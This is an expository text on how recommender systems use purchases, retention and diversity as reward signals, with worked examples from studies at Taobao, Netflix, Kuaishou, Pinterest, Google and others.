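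The two networks also share their representations of users and items, so the purchase network benefits from the far more plentiful click data. On a 1% sample of the Taobao data, the AUC for "click and buy" rose from 0.621 with an ordinary model to 0.644 with the new formula, and to 0.653 when the networks also shared representations. *An Analysis Of Entire Space Multi-Task Models For Post-Click Conversion Prediction* (O'Brien and Liu, 2021) tested several such designs on app installs from ads at Twitter. The designs produced similar gains, which suggests that learning from clicks matters more than the exact design.

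### Sales that arrive late

Someone may buy a sofa a week after clicking on it. If engineers train the model before then, the click is counted as coming from a person who didn't want the sofa. They can avoid this error by waiting until every outcome is certain, but then the model learns from old data.

This error varies by product. Suppose 10% of clicks on both a phone case and a sofa eventually lead to a sale, but 90% of the phone-case sales and 30% of the sofa sales happen within a day. After one day, the phone case appears to convert at 9% and the sofa at 3%. A recommender trained on these figures would favour products that people buy soon after clicking.

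Chapelle (2014), in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*, dealt with ads whose conversions could come a month later. His solution was to model the delay alongside the chance of a conversion. Let p be the chance that a click eventually leads to a sale, and assume that delays follow an exponential curve with an average of m days. The chance that an eventual buyer still hasn't bought after t days is then e<sup>−t/m</sup>, and Bayes' rule gives

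$$P(\text{will buy}\mid\text{no purchase after }t\text{ days})=\frac{p\,e^{-t/m}}{1-p+p\,e^{-t/m}}$$

If the probability p that a click eventually leads to a purchase is 10% and the average delay is two days, a person who hasn't bought one day after clicking still has a 6.3% chance of buying. After ten days the chance is 0.07%. Not having bought after ten days is therefore good evidence that the person won't buy, but after one day it is mostly too early to tell.

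Real delays don't always follow a smooth curve, so some later methods divide time into windows. Tejera Vicente, Hagen and colleagues (2026), in *MTL-MHOL*, use four windows and predict, for each one, the chance h<sub>b</sub> of a conversion in window b if none has happened earlier. The chance of a conversion at any time is

$$P(\text{conversion})=1-\prod_{b=1}^{4}(1-h_b)$$

If the four chances are 3%, 1%, 0.5% and 0.5%, the combined chance is 4.9%. Each window's model trains only on cases whose outcome in that window is already known, and leaves out people who converted in an earlier window. The model for the first window can therefore learn from very recent data, while the models for later windows need older data.

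In tests on data from the advertising company Criteo, with conversions up to 12 days after an impression, the method reduced prediction error by 36.7% compared with always predicting the average conversion rate. An ordinary network that waited for complete outcomes reduced it by 28.9%, and a network using Ma and colleagues' formula reduced it by 30.2%.

Most of the new method's advantage came from getting the average predicted conversion rate right. The ordinary network's average prediction was 3.4 percentage points too high, when the true rate was about 4.9%, because recent buyers entered its training data immediately, while non-buyers entered only after 12 days. When the researchers corrected only this average, the network's score rose to 36.69%, almost the same as the new method's, although they consider this figure optimistic. Predictions that are too high overall do little harm if a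 shop ranks by conversion alone, because the order stays the same, but they do more harm when a value formula adds purchases to clicks and watch time, because purchases then get too much weight.

The amount spent takes even longer to become final. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Delayed Feedback Modeling for Post-Click Gross Merchandise Volume Prediction*, studied ad clicks on Taobao that led to at least one purchase, counting all purchases credited to each click over seven days. Immediate purchases made up only 40% of the final sales value, and the running total passed 60% of that value after a day. In their sample, which overrepresents active customers, 54% of these clicks led to more than one purchase. Their model estimates the final total by scaling up the running total, and handles single and repeat purchases separately.

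### Sales that would have happened anyway

Even a complete and accurate count of sales doesn't reveal how many the recommender caused. Take two items, each of which a shop can show to 1,000 people:

| Item | Sales if shown | Sales if not shown | Sales caused |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 (5%) | 45 (4.5%) | 5 |
| B | 20 (2%) | 5 (0.5%) | 15 |

A recommender that ranks by conversion ranks A first because A sells two and a half times as often as B. But most of A's buyers would have found it without a recommendation, and showing B causes three times as many extra sales as showing A. The difference a recommendation makes is called its *incrementality*.

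A recommender trained on conversions tends to find items that users already want to buy, because those sales are easy to predict. In *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015) give the example of a shopper looking at winter gloves on Amazon who clicks on a recommended hat. The shopper may have been planning to look for a hat next, in which case they call it a convenience click. In a causal click, the shopper would not have visited the product page without the recommendation.

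To separate causal clicks from convenience clicks, they looked for products with a sudden surge of visitors. Suppose a book's page normally gets 100 visits a day, which lead to 12 clicks on recommended books. A television appearance raises these to 1,100 visits and 42 clicks, while the number of people who reach the recommended books directly or by searching stays the same. Interest in those books apparently hasn't changed, so the 30 extra clicks must come from the 1,000 extra visits, a rate of 3%. At that rate, the usual 100 visits would produce 3 causal clicks, and the other 9 were probably convenience clicks.

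The study used nine months of browsing records from 2.1 million people and found more than 4,000 products with suitable surges in visits. The causal click rate was about 3%, and at least 75% of recommendation clicks would probably have happened anyway. The records didn't identify purchases, so the result covers only visits to product pages. It also holds only if people who arrive in a surge behave like ordinary visitors. If they are less inclined to browse, the true causal share is higher than 25%.

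A convenience click still has some value because it saves the customer a search, but a reward based only on incrementality would give no credit for that. Estimating incrementality for each item also takes a large experiment, in which the shop withholds the item from some customers at random. The shop would need about 14,500 people in each group for A's half-point difference to reach twice its standard error, and about 440 for B. Shops therefore have to pool data from similar items and customers, which introduces modelling errors.

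### What Netflix's recommendations add

Netflix sells subscriptions, so its recommendations don't lead to individual purchases, but it can estimate how much viewing they cause. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026) estimated this from 35 days of viewing by about two million American users. The paper's model predicts what a person will watch, if anything, from how well each title matches their viewing history and whether it has a prominent place on the home page. Netflix deliberately includes some random variation in its recommendations, which helps separate the two effects.

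They checked the model against an experiment that made some kinds of title more prominent and others less so, with about a million users in each of eight groups. The predicted shifts in viewing between titles had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual shifts. They then simulated other recommenders.

| Replacement for the current recommender | Change in engagement |
|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% |
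| The most popular titles for everyone | −12% |
| Matrix factorisation, similar to Netflix's approach a decade earlier | −4% |

Engagement here is the chance that a user watches something on a given day. In the simulations, 84% of engagement would remain even with random recommendations, because people can search and continue a series they have started. The simulations may understate the loss, because users would probably learn to trust a bad recommender less.

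The study also compared the chance that people would watch a title recommended to them with the chance that an average user would watch it without a recommendation. *Selection* accounted for 51.3% of the difference, meaning that the recommender had picked people who were already more likely to watch. *Exposure*, the effect of recommending the title to an average user, accounted for 6.8%. The remaining 41.9% was *targeting*, the extra effect of recommending it to people who respond more strongly than average. The recommendation itself, through exposure and targeting, therefore accounted for a little under half of the difference.

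That is more than the quarter found on Amazon, but the two figures measure different things. A person who watches a recommended thriller might otherwise have watched a comedy, so the thriller gains a viewer while Netflix gains no extra viewing. Targeting helped moderately popular titles most. Very popular titles benefit less from targeting because they appeal to almost everyone, and the least popular may be too obscure for the recommender to find their audience.

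Netflix can use the same model to estimate how much viewing it would lose by removing a title, which helps it decide what to license. It has kept those estimates confidential. Zielnicki and colleagues also decline to draw conclusions about users' welfare, because their model doesn't distinguish between the reasons a recommendation works.

### Ranking by profit

A sale can earn the shop a few cents or hundreds of dollars, so a company may multiply the chance of a purchase by its value. Li and colleagues describe a common score for ads:

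$$\text{score}=P(\text{click})\times\lambda\times P(\text{buy}\mid\text{click})\times \text{predicted spending}$$

where λ sets how much to bid for each unit of expected sales. The listed price is a poor substitute for predicted spending because customers use coupons, choose different versions and come back for more.

A shop ranking its own products may use profit instead of spending. Suppose a customer has a 2% chance of buying one item, which earns the shop $5, and a 0.5% chance of buying another, which earns it $30. The expected profits are

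$$0.02\times\$5=\$0.10 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.005\times\$30=\$0.15$$

The second item ranks higher, though the customer is four times as likely to want the first. Over 1,000 impressions, the shop earns $50 more, but 15 fewer people find something they want to buy.

Ranking by profit also rewards higher prices. If the shop raises the price of the first item by $3, its profit per sale becomes $8. The item then outranks the second one as long as its chance of a sale stays above 1.9%, even though the product is no better and the customer is worse off. Competition limits this only among customers who compare prices elsewhere.

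Adding incrementality gives a more complete measure of what a recommendation earns:

$$\text{reward}=\big[P(\text{buy}\mid\text{shown})-P(\text{buy}\mid\text{not shown})\big]\times\text{profit}$$

If A in the earlier example earned $30 per sale and B earned $5, A would again have the higher reward, at 15 cents compared with 7.5 cents for B. This reward measures the shop's interests more accurately than conversions do, but it contains no more information about the customer's interests.

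Customers can still gain from a recommender that a shop runs for its own benefit. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) cites a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues that estimated *consumer surplus*, the difference between what customers would be willing to pay and what they do pay. Personalised rankings produced substantially more surplus than showing everyone the bestsellers, although some customers gained much more than others. This result supports personalisation, but it does not show whether customers gain when a shop ranks by profit. To test that, a shop could rank by the chance of a purchase for one random group of customers and by expected profit for another, then compare the prices they paid, their refunds and whether they came back.

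### Purchases as evidence of preference

People often treat a purchase as the strongest signal of preference, with good reason. Unlike a click, it requires giving up money that could have been spent on something else. Purchases are also harder to make by accident and more expensive to fake.

Refunds offer one way to test the claim. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction*, released data from Taobao that follow each click through to a purchase and a possible refund. They define *net conversion* as a purchase that the customer doesn't send back for a refund:

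$$P(\text{net conversion})=P(\text{buy})\times\big(1-P(\text{refund}\mid\text{buy})\big)$$

Suppose 10% of people who click on one dress buy it, and 30% of those buyers get a refund. For another dress, 8% buy it and 5% of the buyers get a refund. The first dress has the higher conversion rate, but the second has the higher net conversion rate after refunds, at 7.6% compared with 7%.

On Taobao, items with higher conversion rates generally had lower refund rates, which supports the usual view of purchases. But the refund rate rose again among items with conversion rates above 80%. Impulse buying or a few unusual items with very few clicks could explain this rise, but the data don't establish the cause.

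Refunds also complicate the problem of delay, because a late purchase changes a recorded failure into a success and a late refund changes it back. Luo and colleagues found that predicting purchases and refunds separately worked better than predicting net conversions directly. The direct model overestimated net conversions by about 24%, compared with 4% for the separate predictions, although the two approaches were almost equally good at ranking. The study counted refunds only within a six-day window, even though they can come weeks after a purchase, so some of the purchases it recorded as successes were probably refunded later.

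A refund is an imperfect sign of dissatisfaction. Some people order two sizes, intending to return one. Others keep a disappointing $4 gadget because returning it isn't worth the trouble. When people regret an impulse purchase but don't return it, it looks exactly like a purchase they are happy with.

Regret can also exist without the customer knowing about it. Uğurel and Yabe define it as the gap between what a person got and the best available alternative. By that definition, a customer who is content with a pair of shoes still has some regret if the shop listed a better, cheaper pair further down. They propose that a recommender should make no recommendation when the expected regret is too high, but have tested this only in simulations of people choosing outings. A purchase is good evidence that a customer wanted an item at that moment, at that price and among the options on the screen,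 but much weaker evidence that the customer was glad to have bought it or that the shop had nothing better to offer.

### Ads that users learn to ignore

Short-term revenue can be a misleading reward even for a company that cares only about revenue. Suppose a search page has two ads, and each gets a click on 4% of searches, for a total of 8 clicks per 100 searches. A third ad adds 3 clicks, so a two-week test shows 38% more clicks. But if the extra ad is poor and people gradually become 30% less likely to click on any ad, the total falls to 7.7 clicks per 100 searches, slightly below the original 8.

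This loss of interest is called *ad blindness*, and Google's search-ads team found a way to measure it. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains that running a test for longer doesn't work well, because seasonal changes and other updates can hide the small effect of learning. Instead, the team showed one group a different set of ads for about three months, then showed that group and the comparison group the same ads. Any remaining difference in clicks had to come from what people had learned during the test.

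This method gives no answer until the test is over, so the team added a second comparison. Each day, a new random set of users received the changed ads for that day only. They saw the same ads as the long-term group, but only the long-term group had had time to adapt. The difference between the two groups' click rates therefore measured the learning as it happened. Across ten changes to the ad system, users' willingness to click gradually rose towards a new level in some cases and fell towards one in others.

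*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that people became more willing to click after seeing relevant ads that led to good pages, and less willing after seeing poor ones. The team used these results to predict long-term effects from short-term measurements, so that Google didn't have to wait three months to judge every change. In 2011 Google changed its ad auction to put more weight on users' satisfaction after a click. It also cut the number of ads in mobile search by about half over two years, and reports that this was good for both users and the business.

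*Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed* (Yan, Tiwana and colleagues, 2019) describes revenue and engagement as often conflicting objectives. It reports experiments on how members' behaviour changed over time with different ads.

Ad blindness can lower revenue without making users worse off. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis describes a long-running Facebook experiment in which a random group of users sees no ads. In 2022, researchers surveyed more than 53,000 people from this group and the ordinary user base, and found no statistically significant difference in how much the two groups valued Facebook. This may be partly because users learn to ignore ads, and an ad they no longer notice bothers them very little.

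## Return visits and retention

Streaming services and social networks depend on people coming back for months or years, while a shop can profit from a single sale. *The Netflix Recommender System* (Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, 2015) describes how Netflix tested whether changes to its recommender affected member retention and medium-term engagement.

Retention also appeals to operators because it reflects a user's decision to return. When videos start automatically, a person can watch another one by doing nothing, but has to open the app to come back the next day. A recommender that shows mostly clickbait may do well on clicks and watch time for an evening and then lose the user.

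The simplest measure is next-day retention, the share of today's users who open the app tomorrow. Kuaishou also uses one that it calls LT7, which *Coarse-to-fine Dynamic Uplift Modeling for Real-time Video Recommendation* (2024) defines as

$$\text{LT7}=\frac{\text{sum of daily active users over seven days}}{\text{people active at least once in those days}}$$

If 1,000 people use an app during a week and the daily user counts add up to 4,200, LT7 is 4.2 days per person. With hundreds of millions of daily users, Kuaishou regards a change of about 0.01% in LT7 as significant.

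### Late, noisy and shared

Changes in how often people visit can take months. In *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, Wang, Sharma and colleagues (2022) followed two million infrequent users of a large, unnamed platform. Only 2.3% had become frequent users five months later. When the researchers extended the period to ten months, the users who became frequent took a median of 14 weeks to do so.

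People often return to a platform for reasons unrelated to the recommender. Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023) point out in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* that retention at Kuaishou varies with outside events and between weekdays and weekends, and that heavy users return often anyway. A system that credited each video with whatever return followed it would mostly learn which videos heavy users watch.

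The effect of any one recommendation is also tiny. Suppose 60% of users come back the next day, and a change to the whole ranking raises this to 60.05%. A company would need about 7.7 million people in each group for the difference to reach twice its standard error. Detecting the effect of recommending a single video would take far more people.

### Dividing one return among fifty videos

Suppose a user watches 50 videos on Monday evening, saves the 10th, reacts most strongly to the 30th, leaves after the 50th and opens the app again on Tuesday. The system receives a reward of 1 for the return visit, and the problem of determining which videos led to it is known as *credit assignment*.

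| Rule | Video 10 | Video 30 | Video 50 | Each other video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Everything to the last video | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Everything to saved videos | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half to the peak, half to the end | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Change in the predicted chance of return | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

If every video in a session gets an equal share of the credit for a return visit, the system can't learn which ones mattered in that session, although differences may emerge over millions of sessions. The peak-and-end rule comes from psychological research suggesting that people judge a past experience largely by its most intense moment and its ending. *Mend the Measurement Gap* cites *Not All Impressions Are Created Equal* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), a short-video study that used this rule to model return visits and found that impressions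 should not all count equally. The rule is plausible for memory, but the most intense moment in a feed may be unpleasant.

The last row assumes that the system predicted a 60% chance of return before the session. The saved video raised the prediction to 63%, and video 30 raised it to 64%, so all 50 videos together get credit for only 0.04 of the reward. Another 0.60 was already predicted before the session, and the remaining 0.36 is the gap between a 64% chance and an actual return, which is not credited to any particular video. Reinforcement learning assigns credit in roughly this way. It can still credit a video wrongly if, for example, people save more videos on evenings when they have more free time, because the prediction then rises for a reason that has little to do with the video.

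### Return time as a reward

FeedRec, a system from researchers at Tsinghua University and the Chinese shopping company JD.com, puts the time between visits directly into the reward. Zou, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Long-term User Engagement in Recommender Systems*, add up clicks, browsing depth and return time:

$$r_t=\omega_c\,(\text{clicks})+\omega_d\,(\text{items scanned})+\omega_r\,\frac{\beta}{v}$$

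Here v is the time between two visits, β is a constant, and the ω's set how much each part counts. They trained the system with a second network that simulated users, because an untrained recommender would annoy real users. They tested the system on synthetic data and shopping logs.

The fraction β/v gives much larger rewards for very short gaps between visits. With β = 24 and time in hours, the reward is 0.14 for a return after a week, 1 after a day, 12 after two hours and 24 after one hour. Turning a weekly visitor into a daily one therefore adds 0.86, while cutting a two-hour gap to one hour adds 12. A recommender trained this way can increase its reward most through people who already check the app all day.

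Kuaishou's system, RLUR, minimises the total time between sessions. Shortening a gap from a week to a day therefore counts 144 times as much as shortening one from two hours to one. Cai and colleagues divide each gap by the gap predicted for that user and cap the result at 3, so that the system learns mainly from people who return sooner or later than expected. They also train separate recommenders for heavy and light users.

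At each request, RLUR sets eight weights in the value formula, for predicted responses such as watch time, likes and follows, and the app shows the six videos with the highest scores. This makes credit assignment easier than choosing individual videos would, because the system only has to learn how the weights affect return visits, for example whether a higher weight on follows leads to earlier returns.

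RLUR counts the return time only at the last request of a session and gives every earlier request zero. With an ordinary discount of γ = 0.95 per request, only 8% of this reward would reach the first request of a 50-request session. RLUR therefore applies no discount within a session and uses 0.95 from one session to the next. Because one signal per session is still very little to learn from, RLUR also uses watch time and interactions as rewards during training.

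In a live test of RLUR against a standard method of searching for good weights, people opened the app 0.45% more often after 100 days. Daily active users rose by 0.2% and next-day retention by 0.053%. The gains grew slowly for 80 days and then sharply for 20, which the paper doesn't explain. It's also unclear from the test how much the return-time reward contributed, since RLUR differs from the standard method in several ways. In a simulation on the KuaiRand data, the full system cut the average time to return from 2.04 to 1.89 days, and a version that learned only from return time achieved about half of that improvement, which gives a rough idea of the reward's contribution.

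### Learning from whole histories

It may be easier to say which of two users' histories looks better than to score every recommendation in them. PrefRec, which Xue, Sun and colleagues (2023) introduced in *PrefRec*, starts from such comparisons. A "teacher" sees two histories, one in which a person visits more and more often and another in which visits tail off, and picks the first. A reward model then learns a reward r for each step so that the totals fit the teacher's choices:

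$$P(\text{history 1 preferred})=\frac{e^{\sum r\ \text{in history 1}}}{e^{\sum r\ \text{in history 1}}+e^{\sum r\ \text{in history 2}}}$$

If the rewards add up to 2 in the first history and 1 in the second, the model gives the first a 73% chance of being preferred. Many ways of dividing a total among the steps would fit any one choice equally well, so the model can learn the division only from patterns across many comparisons, for example that long views are more common in the histories the teacher picks.

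PrefRec outperformed earlier methods on three test tasks that the researchers devised. The "human preferences" in the paper's title are the teacher's, not those of the app's users. The teacher can also be a computer program. If the program always ranks rising activity higher, PrefRec learns a retention reward indirectly. A teacher with other standards, such as preferring histories in which people stop at a reasonable hour, would produce a different recommender from the same logs.

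### Surrogates for later returns

A *surrogate* is a short-term measure that stands in for a long-term one. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023) notes that clinical trials often judge a treatment by an early health indicator when the real outcome would take too long to observe. A recommender needs surrogates that respond to individual recommendations and also lead to later visits.

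Wang and colleagues at Google used people's behaviour in one month to predict who would become a frequent visitor by the end of the fifth month. The model's AUC was 0.69, but only 0.57 to 0.63 among people who had consumed similar amounts of content at the start. The best predictors were a wide range of topics and short gaps between visits to the home page.

The team then tried both as rewards. The first version gave an item 11 times its usual reward if the user consumed it and returned to the home page for another worthwhile item within a set time. The second gave an item more reward if it broadened the user's viewing. Both increased measures of visiting frequency in live tests, the first mainly among infrequent visitors. These tests are much better evidence than the predictions, because people with more free time may both explore more topics and visit more often. The home-page reward is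 barely a surrogate, since a quick return to the home page is itself a return visit.

Raw activity can even be a misleading sign of whether people will return more often. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) studied people who had been active on Pinterest, a site for collecting images, on no more than one day a week. They tried to predict which of them would soon be active on at least three days a week, as about 4% were. More clicks than usual seemed to be a good sign, but a higher rate of clicks per image shown than the person's usual rate predicted less future activity. Saves and deep exploration of related images were good signs under both measures.

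Pinterest used these results to credit each recommended image with the saves, downloads and screenshots that followed in the same session, giving less credit for later actions. Weekly active users rose by about 0.1%. Another reward penalised images that people opened and left within a second. Overall results looked good at first, but longer measurement showed that retention was getting worse among less active users, who decide faster. After Pinterest lowered the limit to half a second for this group and retuned the weights, daily and weekly use showed good trends in both groups.

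The Pinterest paper links deeper actions to longer sessions, longer sessions to earlier returns, and earlier returns to retention. People whose sessions lasted over 20 minutes came back about 2.7 hours sooner at the median than people with shorter sessions. But keen users tend to have long sessions and short gaps between visits, so this comparison doesn't show that lengthening a session makes people return sooner.

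Netflix still treats retention as its main goal but considers it impractical to optimise alone. Pan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix*, describe a proxy reward that can combine plays, completions and thumbs. A member may take weeks to finish a series, so the system predicts whether they will, and the prediction improves as they watch more. Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Impatient Bandits*, similarly use a model to estimate a delayed reward from everything known so far.

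Pan and colleagues report that models that predicted the proxy better often had no effect, or a negative one, on measures of long-term satisfaction in live tests. When this happens, they revise the proxy and test again, so they still judge the result by the slower, long-term measures.

### Checking surrogates against longer tests

The simplest surrogate for retention at two months is retention at two weeks. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) calls such measures *auto-surrogates*. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which summarises a workshop with experts from 15 platforms, reports that across those 200 Netflix tests, the decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. Workshop participants found that more elaborate surrogates rarely did much better.

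Elaborate surrogates also depend on the strong assumption that the short-term measures capture every way a change affects long-term outcomes. If a change makes people trust a service less without altering this week's clicks, a surrogate built from clicks won't reflect the loss of trust. Pandora, a music service, checked several statistical methods against a 21-month experiment on advertising. The methods often gave biased estimates of the long-term effect, and some got its direction wrong.

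A surrogate can stop predicting the long-term outcome once a team tries to raise it. One workshop participant gave the example of a company that finds a link between activity after 7 days and activity after 60, and then sends everyone a notification every seventh day. Activity on day 7 would rise, but that would no longer be a reason to expect more activity on day 60.

Even retention can be misleading in a short test. Sigerson and colleagues report that, on social media, a change in ranking takes about a month to have half of its eventual effect on the number of daily users. If the effect approaches its final size exponentially, a two-week test shows only 29% of it (1 − 2<sup>−0.5</sup>). Multiplying the early result by 3.4 would give the right size on average, but it would also multiply the random error.

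Sometimes the short-term and long-term effects have opposite signs:

| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time recovered and overtook the comparison group's by three months |
| Facebook used fewer quality terms for a random group | Impressions up about 0.4% after one month | Lower overall activity after two years |
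| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | Time spent was higher after a year |
| Bing deliberately showed worse search results | People put more effort into refining searches | People came back less often |

The quality terms in Facebook's ranking raised or lowered posts according to scores that were the same for every viewer. Removing the terms for clickbait and for "ad farms", sites that exist mainly to show advertising, had the largest effect. The Bing experiment suggests how such reversals happen. Searchers at first worked harder to finish the same task, then gradually lost confidence in the search engine, much as Google's users had learned to ignore poor ads. A reward based on the number of searches would have scored the worse results higher.

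Most workshop participants considered reversals rare and thought they were overrepresented in published work because they make good stories. Microsoft researchers reported in 2012 that they couldn't find a single experiment in which a significant result had become significant in the opposite direction. This is somewhat reassuring, but companies usually stop tests with very bad early results, so nobody learns how those would have ended. The participants listed content quality, aggressive charging in games and some pricing tests among the areas where reversals are more common. A two-week test is therefore probably least trustworthy when a team is deciding whether to keep a rule against clickbait.

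### Habit, lock-in and compulsion

These reversals are the best argument that retention tracks users' welfare. YouTube and Facebook measured activity rather than return visits, but over months or years, total activity depends heavily on who still visits. In both cases, people eventually used the service more when it showed them less of the material the company considered poor, so a long-term reward would have favoured those changes.

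An increase in return visits doesn't always benefit users. A person may open an app out of habit, or because friends and local groups use nothing else. Someone may also return compulsively, against their own plans. A subscriber may stay because cancelling is a nuisance. These cases earn the same reward as visits that users welcome. The reward can also miss a benefit, since a person who finds a job through a recruitment site has a good reason to stop visiting it.

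Competition weakens some of these objections. If a rival offers the same videos and switching is easy, staying is better evidence that a person values the service. But a recommender that makes an app harder to stop using can also make people less likely to try the rival, so retention can rise even if people don't value the service more.

Test results can also be too favourable because of who takes part. Sigerson and colleagues note that short experiments over-represent heavy users and omit anyone who stays away throughout. The people omitted include former users who left in frustration. Someone who opens an app every day is certain to appear in a one-week test, while someone who visits on one random day a month has roughly a one-in-four chance.

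Platforms have difficulty measuring directly whether people who return more often are better off. The workshop described by Cunningham and colleagues found that ranking changes seldom affect satisfaction or well-being enough for a typical experiment to detect. A company can therefore measure a 0.05% rise in retention without being able to tell whether users' lives have become slightly better or worse.

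Operators can at least avoid rewarding the visits most likely to be compulsive. FeedRec's formula increases the reward whenever the gap between visits shortens, and the increase is largest when the gap is already short. LT7 counts each day only once, so repeat visits on the same day add no reward. It still can't distinguish a daily habit that someone enjoys from one they are trying to break.

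## Diversity as an objective

Operators calculate diversity from the recommended items, whereas ratings, clicks, purchases and return visits come from user actions. Diversity scores are almost perfectly reliable because the same list always gets the same score. Their validity is harder to establish, because a list can score well on a diversity formula and still look monotonous to the user.

Operators add diversity because ranking models usually score each item separately. If someone follows football, ten clips of the same goal may all get high scores, although the fifth is worth little after the first four. *CAViaR* (2023), a paper on video recommendations on Facebook, notes that models trained to predict engagement tend to put very similar videos at the top.

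### Measures of variety

*Intra-list distance* is the average dissimilarity between pairs of items in a list. For k items, where s<sub>ij</sub> is the similarity of items i and j, it is

$$\text{ILD}=\frac{2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j}(1-s_{ij})$$

*Calibration* is the match between a list and the user's own mix of interests. If category g makes up a share p<sub>g</sub> of the user's history and q<sub>g</sub> of the list, a simple measure of the mismatch is

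$$\text{mismatch}=\tfrac12\sum_g |p_g-q_g|$$

Suppose 70% of what a person watches is drama and 30% is comedy. Two titles have a similarity of 1 if they share a genre and 0 if they don't.

| List of ten | Intra-list distance | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| 10 dramas | 0 | 0.3 |
| 7 dramas, 3 comedies | 0.47 | 0 |
| 5 dramas, 5 comedies | 0.56 | 0.2 |

A ranker that scores titles separately can easily recommend ten dramas if each drama is a slightly safer choice for the user than any comedy. Maximising intra-list distance, which measures how much the titles in a list differ from each other, produces an even split between the two genres, even though the user has never shown any sign of wanting one.

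*Catalogue coverage* is the share of the catalogue that appears in at least one user's recommendations. It can fall while individual lists become more varied. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of four users who each consume a different item, A, B, C or D, until a recommender leads all of them to consume A and B. Each user then consumes two items instead of one, but the number of different items consumed across the group falls from four to two.

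Coverage counts an item shown once the same as an item shown a million times. Researchers therefore often add the *Gini coefficient*, which is 0 when all items get equal exposure and close to 1 when a few items get nearly all of it. The two measures can disagree. Li and colleagues tested four generative recommenders, which produce an item's identifier piece by piece, as a language model produces a sentence, on a smaller version of the KuaiRecV2 data. With 50 recommendations per user, the most accurate model covered only 0.19% of the catalogue, compared with 0.99% for the least accurate, but had the lowest Gini coefficient of the four, at 0.91. This is possible because the calculation left out items that never appeared, so it measured only how evenly exposure was spread among the items each model recommended.

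*Novelty* is how unfamiliar an item is, either to this user or to people in general. *Diversified recommendations of cultural activities with personalized determinantal point processes* (Ibrahim, Bederina and colleagues, 2025) describes how novelty is scored in pass Culture, a French government app that gives young people credit to spend on culture. A recommendation earns 2.5 points for a category that is new to the user, 2 for a new type of venue, 1 for a new subcategory, and half a point each for a new venue and a new genre. A first trip to the theatre can earn the full 6.5 points. For a regular manga reader, a manga in an unfamiliar genre from the usual bookshop earns half a point.

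### Varied people instead of varied items

Some platforms also measure the diversity of the people who respond to an item. Ranking by this measure is called bridging-based ranking. Suppose one comment gets 90 likes from the political left and 10 from the right, while another gets 40 from each. The first comment ranks higher by total likes, 100 to 80, but the second ranks higher if the platform uses the smaller of each comment's two counts, 40 to 10.

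Participants in the workshop described by Cunningham and colleagues generally thought that this kind of broad appeal was associated with quality. An internal Facebook study of comments in 2020 found that comments with a politically mixed audience tended to be of much higher quality than those with a like-minded audience, as shown by signs such as more helpful and respectful language. Twitter's Community Notes, which lets users add corrections to posts, prioritises notes that appeal to people on both sides of the main divide in opinion about the post. Twitter's researchers found that people rated these notes as more helpful and that the notes corrected false information better.

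A reward signal for broad appeal comes from user behaviour and measures the quality of an item. It doesn't make a list more varied, because ten nearly identical videos of a rescued dog could all appeal to a broad audience. It may also lower the ranking of an accurate comment that one side dislikes, even if comments with broad appeal are better on average.

### Maximal marginal relevance

The best-known way to add variety builds the list one item at a time. Wang, Soldo and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Item Dissimilarities*, trace it to a 1998 paper by Carbonell and Goldstein on ordering documents. At each step, *maximal marginal relevance* (MMR) picks the item with the highest

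$$\text{score}(i)=\lambda\,\text{rel}(i)-(1-\lambda)\max_{j\in S}\text{sim}(i,j)$$

where S is the set of items already chosen, rel is relevance, sim is similarity, and λ sets how much relevance counts.

Suppose item A has a relevance of 0.9 and ranks first. Item B has a relevance of 0.85 but a similarity of 0.95 to A, so with λ = 0.7 it scores 0.7 × 0.85 − 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.31. Item C has a relevance of only 0.6 but a similarity of 0.1 to A, so it scores 0.7 × 0.6 − 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.39 and ranks second. B would rank second at any λ above about 0.77, so a small change in λ can change what people see.

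### Determinantal point processes

A *determinantal point process* (DPP) scores a set of items as a whole. Imagine each item as an arrow whose length is its relevance and whose direction represents its content. Two long arrows that point in different directions span a large parallelogram, while two that point almost the same way span a thin one. The score of a pair is the square of this area:

$$\det=q_i^2\,q_j^2\,(1-s_{ij}^2)$$

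where q is relevance. For A and B, this is 0.9² × 0.85² × (1 − 0.95²) = 0.057. For A and C, it is 0.9² × 0.6² × (1 − 0.1²) = 0.289, about five times as much, so the DPP also prefers C.

MMR and the DPP can give different results once there are three items. Suppose a list already has a crime film and a comedy with a similarity of 0, and the next candidate is a crime comedy exactly halfway between them, with a similarity of 0.71 to each. MMR lowers the crime comedy's score by 0.21. The DPP gives the whole set a score of zero, however relevant the crime comedy is, because the three arrows lie in one plane and span no volume. Few viewers would consider the crime comedy worthless because the list already had the other two films.

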